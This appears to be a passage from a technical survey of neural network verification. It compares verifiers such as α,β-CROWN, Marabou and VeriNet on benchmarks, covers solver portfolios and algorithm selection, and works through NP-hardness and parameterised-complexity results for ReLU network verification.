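Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up the fast approach further. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts of an input region at once. OVAL also works in batches on a GPU, but it can switch to a tighter relaxation than the triangle relaxation. VeriNet passes its subproblems to a linear-programming solver and spreads the work over CPU cores.

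Slower, more precise methods help most on small networks near the critical radius, where even a small relaxation error prevents a proof. For example, NeuralSAT and nnenum both proved more than α,β-CROWN on Troxell and colleagues' queries, which use set fractions of the exact critical radius.

On queries with counterexamples, a verifier's attack can matter more than its bounds. In Davis and Wu's tests of α,β-CROWN on four image benchmarks, the initial attack found every counterexample before branching began. VeriNet also searches later, running a local search around any possible counterexample its solver returns. This search may succeed where the initial attack failed.

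### The 2024 assessment

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from earlier studies, 41 for digits and 38 for CIFAR-10. The comparison used 100 images per network and took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The verifiers ran with their default settings, as a new user would run them, and had an hour per query. Five ran on a single CPU core with 3 GB of memory. The other three used a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017.

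Besides counting solved queries, the group measured how much each verifier adds to the others. A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of queries it alone solved. Its Shapley value is the number of queries it adds when verifiers are combined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. This splits the credit for each query equally among the verifiers that solved it, so a query solved by four verifiers adds a quarter to each one's value.

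The table covers ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 queries for each type of image. The last two measures compare each verifier only with others on the same type of hardware. BaDNB is part of OVAL, and β-CROWN is an earlier form of α,β-CROWN.

| Verifier | Hardware | Digits: solved | Solved by it alone | Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | Solved by it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
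| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |

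Among the CPU verifiers, VeriNet solved the most digit queries but had the smallest marginal contribution. BaBSB, which splits the input region and so works poorly on images, solved the fewest, but it solved 23 queries that no other CPU verifier solved.

Many of the differences in which queries verifiers solve reflect compatibility rather than difficulty. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on digits were errors, not timeouts. Neurify accepted images only in certain formats, and 1,000 of its 1,629 failures on digits were also errors. On CIFAR-10, every CPU verifier returned errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries.

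The CIFAR-10 counts also reflect success at finding counterexamples more than success at proving robustness. The five CPU verifiers together solved 972 queries, 946 of them by finding a counterexample. Neurify solved 915 queries but proved only 20 properties. nnenum solved the fewest queries, 76, but proved all 26 of the properties that any of the five verifiers proved.

The ranking also changed with the radius. König and colleagues repeated the tests at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. On digits, Marabou was far behind most of the other CPU verifiers at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones. Across all nine, it solved 9,457 digit queries, compared with VeriNet's 15,800. However, 784 of these were solved only by Marabou, nearly twice the number solved only by VeriNet.

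The group also compared verifiers on an equal budget. Renting a suitable GPU machine cost about 47 times as much as renting a CPU machine, so the GPU verifiers' time limit was cut from an hour to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 digit queries, only two fewer than with the full hour. On other benchmarks, too, few queries finish late in a long run.

König and colleagues found less variety when they reanalysed the 2022 competition, for which developers had tuned their verifiers to each benchmark. Among the GPU verifiers, β-CROWN was ahead in every category. But on convolutional and residual networks, where β-CROWN solved 312 queries and Marabou solved 122, Marabou solved 36 that no other entrant did, compared with 15 for β-CROWN.

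### Later comparisons

The software in that assessment is now several years old, and α,β-CROWN has since extended its lead. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026.

Kaulen and colleagues also found a clear leader when they ran three verifiers on H100 graphics processors with their developers' competition settings. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries on all eleven benchmarks, although it was the only one that could process the vision transformer. On the ten benchmarks that VeriNet could also process, α,β-CROWN solved 5,534 queries and VeriNet 4,558. On the six that OVAL could process, α,β-CROWN solved 3,935 and OVAL 3,005.

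Second place depended on the benchmark. VeriNet solved 580 queries and OVAL 430 on a fully connected digit classifier, but OVAL solved more on a small convolutional one, 958 to VeriNet's 931. These totals do not show how many of the queries that α,β-CROWN missed the other two could solve.

Troxell and colleagues used a server with 32 CPU cores and no GPU, and their results are much more mixed. The table gives the number of correct answers, and a dash means the verifier could not process the network.

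| Queries | Total | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Fractions of exact critical radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Worst case at a corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Convolutional neuron pairs | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant inputs to later layers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Shrinking perturbations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
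| Attention, two constructions | 35 | 35 | – | 35 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial activations | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| MNIST_fc (digits, fully connected) | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| oval21 (convolutional) | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| All | 345 | 249 | 180 | 241 | 215 | 145 |

α,β-CROWN's lead in the total comes entirely from the attention and polynomial networks, which several of the others could not process. On the remaining 288 queries, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each solved 198 and NeuralSAT 195.

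α,β-CROWN did not come first on either of the two competition benchmarks, which use trained networks. PyRAT led on MNIST_fc but solved only 8 of 30 queries on oval21, where Marabou led with 20. These results differ from Kaulen and colleagues' probably in large part because the verifiers ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN's search depends on processing large batches. Kaulen and colleagues' GPU tests also did not include Marabou or PyRAT. With only 30 queries, small differences on oval21 could be due to chance.

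### The single best and virtual best solvers

The single best solver is the verifier with the best overall result on a set of queries. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical one that matches the best verifier on each query. No method that chooses among the same verifiers can beat the virtual best solver, so the gap between the two solvers is the most that choosing a verifier for each query can gain.

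Suppose two verifiers have a limit of 100 seconds per query, and a timeout counts as 100 seconds.

| Query | Verifier A (s) | Verifier B (s) | Virtual best (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | Timeout | 20 |
| 3 | Timeout | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 125 | 190 | 35 |

Each verifier solves two of the three queries, and A is the single best solver because its total time is shorter. The virtual best solver solves all three in 35 seconds, so its gap over A is one query and 90 seconds. Suppose a selection method wrongly picks B for the first query but chooses correctly for the others. It solves all three in 110 seconds, which closes the whole gap in solved queries but only 17 per cent of the gap in time.

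König and colleagues found a fairly small gap between the number of queries solved by the best single verifier and the number solved by at least one verifier. At ε = 0.012, the best CPU verifier solved 1,799 digit queries, and at least one of the five solved 1,913. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 915 and 972. For the GPU verifiers, they were 2,247 and 2,308 on digits and 2,332 and 2,364 on CIFAR-10. Choosing the right verifier for each query would therefore have solved between 1 and 6 per cent more queries than using the best one throughout.

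Troxell and colleagues' results leave more room for improvement on trained networks. Marabou had the highest combined score on MNIST_fc and oval21, with 58 of 120. Using PyRAT on MNIST_fc and Marabou on oval21 would have raised the score to 67. The virtual best solver may score even higher, because it can also switch verifiers between queries on the same benchmark.

### Portfolios, configuration and selection

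A parallel portfolio runs several verifiers on the same query and stops when one returns an answer. It needs no prediction, but it divides the available computing power. If A and B in the example share one processor equally, every run takes twice as long. The portfolio then solves the three queries in 10, 40 and 20 seconds, which closes 61 per cent of the gap in time.

König and colleagues tested pairs of CPU verifiers in this way, giving each verifier half an hour instead of an hour. On digits, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 queries, 18 more than VeriNet alone, which closed 16 per cent of the gap to the virtual best of the five. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 queries and closed 84 per cent of the gap. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain probably came from extra counterexamples.

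Spek (2023) built *Auto-Verify*, software that runs portfolios of up to four verifiers. On benchmarks that included digits and CIFAR images, portfolios were up to 1.5 times as fast as a single verifier and reduced timeouts by up to about 11 per cent.

A portfolio can also consist of one program run with different settings. The speed of a mixed-integer solver depends heavily on its many settings. Automated configuration searches for good ones by running the solver on sample queries. König, van Rijn and Hoos (2022) applied it to two verifiers built on such solvers, Venus and Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify. No single configuration was reliably better than the default. One was 500 times as fast as the default on one query but timed out on another that the default could solve.

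They therefore used a method called Hydra to build a portfolio of configurations. König explains that Hydra adds configurations one at a time and scores each candidate by how much it improves the portfolio. Suppose the first configuration takes 10 seconds on one query and 200 on another. On the same queries, candidate X takes 300 and 5 seconds, and candidate Y takes 90 and 130. Y is faster in total, but Hydra chooses X because adding X reduces the portfolio's best times to 10 and 5 seconds, while adding Y reduces them only to 10 and 130.

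The resulting portfolios reduced average CPU time by a factor of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus, and solved more queries within the time limit. These gains are relative to the same verifiers with default settings, so they do not show that either could compete with current GPU verifiers. Spek later tried to configure the verifiers in a mixed portfolio and found no meaningful improvement. The obstacles were long running times, large differences between queries and frequent verifier errors.

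Algorithm selection instead uses features of a query to choose one verifier before the search starts. This avoids dividing computing power among several verifiers, but a wrong choice can leave a query unsolved that another verifier would have solved. The approach is common in software verification, where *CHCVerif* (2025) reports that about a third of the entries in a 2025 competition used selection or a portfolio. For neural networks, Kareem (2023) studied selection among methods based on mixed-integer programming in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the features they use to predict timeouts could also guide selection, but leave this to future work.

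No published results from 2025 or 2026 seem to measure how much of the gap between the single best and virtual best solvers such a selector closes. The closest recent work, *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), uses a fixed order. It first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit, then passes the unsolved queries to a mixed-integer solver that treats only some neurons exactly. This works without prediction because α,β-CROWN answers most easy queries quickly, so the slower solver runs only on the hard ones.

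Some selection already happens within individual verifiers. MN-BaB can split neurons, split the input region or pass the whole query to a mixed-integer solver, and α,β-CROWN has similar options. In the competition, developers choose among such options for each benchmark in advance. An automatic selector would have to improve on those choices, not just on the default settings that König and colleagues tested.

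## NP-hardness and what it says about practical queries

Verification is NP-hard, so even a well-chosen and well-configured verifier will probably take too long on some queries. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) defines the decision problem as determining whether g(x) ≤ τ for every x in a given box of inputs, where g(x) is the output of a ReLU network and τ is a threshold. A counterexample here is an input in the box with g(x) > τ, whereas in earlier sections it was an input that made the margin negative.

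If a property does not hold, running the network once on a counterexample confirms this. When counterexamples exist, at least one has a manageable number of digits, because the linear program for its activation pattern reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible region. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time.

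Proving that the property holds is a problem in coNP, the counterpart of NP. A finished branch-and-bound tree is a proof, but it can have exponentially many branches. If every true property had a short proof, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. Competition practice follows the same divide. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, entrants had to supply an input for each violation they reported, but requiring proofs that properties hold was only a long-term goal.

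A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, a fast translation of a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Proofs for verification often start from 3-SAT, where each clause of a formula contains three literals (variables or negated variables).

### From many outputs to one

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) summarises the early NP-hardness results. Katz and colleagues, who introduced Reluplex, proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer, but their construction needs more outputs than inputs. Weng and colleagues (2018) proved it for a single output but allowed any number of hidden layers.

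A proof in Bollig's lecture notes shows what the extra outputs can do. If the literals r₁, r₂ and r₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. A formula with k clauses is satisfiable if the sum over its clauses can reach k. But a box also contains fractions, and with every input at 1/2 the sum reaches k for any formula. Bollig therefore adds an output for each variable,

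ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1, and requires all these outputs to be zero.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that an earlier published proof of NP-hardness fails to restrict inputs to 0 and 1. The proof used the condition ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε, where ε is a small constant, but every x between 0 and 1 satisfies it. Replacing it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only when x is 0 or 1, fixes the proof, so the theorem is still true.

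Later proofs established hardness for simpler networks. Soltanalian credits Sälzer and Lange (2021) with proving it for highly restricted shallow networks. Hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output remained an open question until the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues, who note that an earlier theorem in geometry already implied it.

Their reduction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The question is whether someone can divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and computes

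φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 have weights 2, −1 and −3. Putting vertex 1 in its own group corresponds to the input (1, 0, 0), where the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Froese and colleagues prove that if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive at an input that describes a division of the vertices into two groups.

Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies φ(x) by the same number, so any positive output also occurs, scaled down, arbitrarily close to the origin. Changing the biases moves this behavior from the origin to any chosen point. The problem therefore stays hard for every fixed region that contains a small ball, so a query can be hard even when the perturbation radius is small. In these queries, however, every neuron changes phase exactly at the chosen point, and the output there equals the threshold. A trained network is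 unlikely to behave like this at an image it classifies with some confidence.

### A network built from clauses

Soltanalian's reduction also uses one hidden layer and one output, but its answers don't depend on an output exactly at the threshold. Each literal ℓ is either x or 1 − x, and each clause gets four neurons:

- three literal neurons, ReLU(ℓⱼ − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3
- one overflow neuron, ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1

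The table evaluates the network for the single clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃".

| Input | From literal neurons | From overflow neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

Each true clause adds 1/3 to the output, no matter how many of its literals are true, because the overflow neuron subtracts the surplus. False clauses add nothing, so if u of the m clauses are false, the output is (m − u)/3.

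Fractional inputs cannot produce a higher output than inputs of 0 and 1. Let δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Compared with rounding all the inputs, leaving xᵢ as a fraction subtracts δᵢ/3 from the output for each place where the variable occurs in the formula. It can add back at most δᵢ/3 per occurrence, and only in clauses that are false after rounding. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the maximum over the unit box is (m − u\*)/3, where u\* is the smallest number of false clauses any assignment can achieve. If τ is slightly below m/3, the query has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

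All 4m neurons are unstable. Over the unit box, each literal neuron's pre-activation ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, and each overflow neuron's ranges from −1/3 to 2/3. These ranges are exact, as in any first layer, so the instability is not a result of loose bounds.

The first bound from the triangle relaxation does not help determine whether the formula is satisfiable. The relaxation allows each literal neuron to output up to ℓ/2. With every input at 1/2, the literal neurons of a clause can then contribute 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the overflow neuron subtracts only 1/6. This leaves 1/3 per clause and m/3 in total, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

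One of Soltanalian's test formulas has three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of negating the variables, so every assignment makes exactly one clause false. The true maximum is 7/3, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 8/3. If τ = 5/2, the property holds, but the relaxation's bound is too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to split.

Splitting a literal neuron restricts its variable to one side of 1/2, which fixes all the literal neurons for that variable. The bound is still 8/3 after one variable is split but drops to 7/3 after two, so the proof takes four branches.

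Take q copies of this network, each with its own inputs, and let τ = 5q/2. The bound starts at 8q/3 and falls by 1/3 for each copy in which the verifier has split two variables. It must fall by q/6 to reach τ, so every branch must include two splits in each of at least half the copies. A verifier that splits only literal neurons therefore needs 2^q branches. With 60 copies, the network has 1,920 neurons and the search has about 10^18 branches. A program that detected that the copies share no inputs could verify each one separately, using 240 branches in total.

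### Few unstable neurons or few inputs

NP-hardness measures difficulty by the size of the whole query. Parameterised complexity studies whether a problem becomes easy when one quantity k is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × p(s) steps, where s is the size of the query, p is a polynomial and f can grow arbitrarily fast. Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unstable neurons U, because solving 2^U linear programs is always enough to settle the query.

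If the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, solving time must grow exponentially with U on some queries. Under ETH, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^o(n) time, meaning time that grows more slowly than every exponential in n. This is known to imply that the time must also grow exponentially with the number of clauses on some formulas. Since the clause network has four unstable neurons per clause, no complete verifier can solve every query in 2^o(U) time, times a polynomial. Counting phase combinations does not give this lower bound. The growth may still be much slower than 2^U. For the clause network, 2^n linear programs are enough, one for each way of putting the n variables above or below 1/2.

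Having a small number of inputs d gives a weaker guarantee. Enumerating the regions of a network with h hidden layers of at most n neurons takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial factor. This is polynomial in n for any fixed d and h, but the exponent grows with d. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, n^d is 10^6 for two inputs, 10^15 for five and 10^30 for ten. A fixed-parameter algorithm taking, say, 2^d × n² steps would need only about 10^9 for ten inputs.

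The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues shows that a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification, with the number of inputs as the parameter, is unlikely to exist even for networks with one hidden layer. Ordinary reductions from 3-SAT cannot establish this because they use an input for every variable. The paper instead reduces from a clique problem, where the task is to find k vertices in a graph, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The resulting network has a number of inputs proportional to k, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would also give one for the clique problem. This makes verification W[1]-hard, and computer scientists believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

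Depth makes the problem harder, and each extra layer moves it up a level in a hierarchy of classes that begins with W[1]. Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. Froese and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d if the ETH holds. Region enumeration is therefore close to optimal in the worst case.

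Other questions about the same networks can be easier. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. For a layer with d input dimensions, the search has at most (d + 1)^d nodes, however many neurons the layer has. With five dimensions, that is 7,776 nodes.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody has proved.

| Assumption | Meaning | Result that depends on it |
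|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-hard problems | No complete verifier is fast on every query |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Clique problems are not fixed-parameter tractable in k | Few inputs do not make verification fixed-parameter tractable |
| ETH | 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case | Time is exponential in U, and region enumeration is nearly optimal |
| NP ⊄ BPP | Random choices do not make all of NP solvable in polynomial time | Noise on the weights does not make every network easy |

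P ≠ NP is the weakest of the four assumptions, since each of the others implies it. Soltanalian, in a July 2026 report, and Froese and colleagues, in a September 2026 revision, still treat the assumptions they use as standard. If an assumption turned out to be false, the results in its row would lose their support, but measured running times would not change.

The theorems also do not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. ACAS Xu networks have h = 6, d = 5 and n = 50, so n^(hd) is 50^30, or about 10^51. Yet the best verifiers answered every ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition.

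### Noise on the weights

Hard queries might depend on exact coincidences between weights, which real networks would not have. Smoothed analysis tests this idea by taking the worst possible problem and averaging an algorithm's running time over small random changes to every number in it. Spielman and Teng (2004) used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, although it takes exponential time on some specially built programs.

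Soltanalian shows that verification has no such guarantee. In his model, every weight and bias of the original network lies between −1 and 1. Each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005, and is then rounded. If a complete verifier took polynomial time on average for the noisy version of every network, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm.

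The proof needs formulas whose answers the noise cannot easily change. A theorem by Håstad provides them by showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The clause network's maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most m/3 − m/30 for a formula of the second kind. If the threshold is halfway between these two values, the maximum is always at least m/60, or about 0.017m, away from it.

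Soltanalian then adds up how much each changed weight could move the output at any input in the box. This total averages at most about 0.009m, apart from a small rounding error. Both the distance to the threshold and the total effect of the noise grow in proportion to m, but the random variation in that total grows more slowly. The chance that noise changes the answer is therefore at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04 per cent for the smallest formulas in the proof. A fast verifier for noisy networks would almost always give the right answer about the original formula.

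The neurons also stay unstable under noise of this size, because a literal neuron's pre-activation ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes of about 0.0005 barely move the endpoints.

Computer experiments suggest that the proof's noise level is lower than it needs to be. Soltanalian tested the eight-clause network and a satisfiable variant of the same size. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.042, 86 times the theorem's level, single networks kept the right answer 69.5 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds. Combinations of 128 copies kept it 99.1 per cent of the time. At 0.063, extra copies did not bring this share close to 100 per cent, because the noise systematically shifted the maximum in one direction.

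The margin, or distance to the threshold, also matters. When only one of the copies contained a false clause, the margin stayed the same as the network grew. The highest noise level at which the proof's method could still guarantee the answer half the time fell from about 0.0012 for one copy to 0.000008 for 128. Small noise might therefore change the answer to hard queries with narrow margins, but queries with wide margins can also be hard.

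The theorem covers the worst choice of original network, with the input box and threshold unchanged, so it does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify. Soltanalian also notes that fast algorithms remain possible for restricted cases, such as networks with few unstable neurons, a fixed number of inputs or wide margins produced by training.

### Verifiers on networks compiled from formulas

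Researchers have turned such reductions into benchmarks, mainly because they know the right answers in advance. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* includes 96 networks compiled from formulas with 5 to 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Each clause becomes one neuron, and each variable adds two more to exclude fractional values.

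The study ran eight general software verifiers on C programs that implement the networks, with 15 minutes of processor time per query. ESBMC solved 16 of the 96 queries, all correctly, covering the twelve networks with five variables and four of those with eight. Queries without a counterexample took longer and were the first to time out as the networks grew. CBMC gave 41 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and the other six verifiers gave one correct answer between them.

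NP-hardness probably does not explain these failures. ESBMC solved none of the networks for 13-variable formulas, although each formula has only 8,192 possible assignments. The unsatisfiable formulas also have short refutations. The study built each from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁" by repeatedly replacing a clause c with "c or x" and "c or not x". Reversing these steps refutes the formula, so even the largest, with 864 clauses, has a refutation of 863 steps. The difficulty more likely comes from reasoning about C code and the rounding of every arithmetic operation. ESBMC also solved only 6 of 96 queries about networks trained to approximate a polynomial.

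Dedicated network verifiers avoid that work by treating the network as a mathematical function. The 2025 competition included a benchmark called SAT ReLU, with 100 networks compiled from random 3-SAT formulas of 2 to 100 variables. The largest possible network has 700 hidden neurons. If the benchmark uses the construction in the software study, up to 600 of those neurons are unstable, and the triangle relaxation cannot prove any of the benchmark's properties without splitting.

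On each benchmark, the best verifier gets 100 points and the others get points in proportion to its result. α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 on the 16 main benchmarks when the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples, so no other entrant did better on SAT ReLU under that rule. However, a relative score does not show how many of the 100 queries α,β-CROWN answered. It is also unclear how hard the formulas were, since a random 3-SAT formula can be easy even when it has many variables.

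### How trained networks differ

The share of unstable neurons is one clear difference. Every neuron in the clause network is unstable, whereas fewer than 1 per cent looked unstable in Tjeng and colleagues' large certified classifier. The lower share alone does not explain the short solving times, because with 312 unstable neurons the fixed-parameter guarantee still allows up to 2^312 linear programs, and the solver needed eight on average.

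The quality of the bounds explains more. For the clause network, the triangle relaxation gives the same first bound whatever the formula. On trained networks, the first bounds or a simple attack often settle the query, as they did for nearly half of those in the 2026 competition. Certified training favours weights that make this happen, whereas the weights in the reductions are chosen to represent a formula, regardless of how tight the bounds will be.

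Splits also differ in how much they improve the bound. In the eight-clause network, all three variables have equal influence, and the first split does not improve the bound. In a trained network, some neurons affect the margin far more than others, so a verifier with a good splitting rule can make progress early. Trained networks tend to have this advantage but do not always, as the earlier colour-photograph classifier showed.

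Queries on trained networks can come closer to the worst case when the perturbation radius is near the input's critical radius. Timeouts on these queries do not show that the networks contain anything like a hard formula, since another verifier sometimes answers the same query quickly.

An average-case theorem about how hard trained networks are to verify would need a realistic probability distribution over networks and input regions. The NP-hardness proofs and Soltanalian's theorem do not use one, because they concern the worst-case network. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does concern typical networks, but it counts activation patterns rather than measuring solving time, and its assumptions fit random weights better than trained ones. It suggests that enumerating regions should usually take far less computation than n^(hd) for networks with few inputs.
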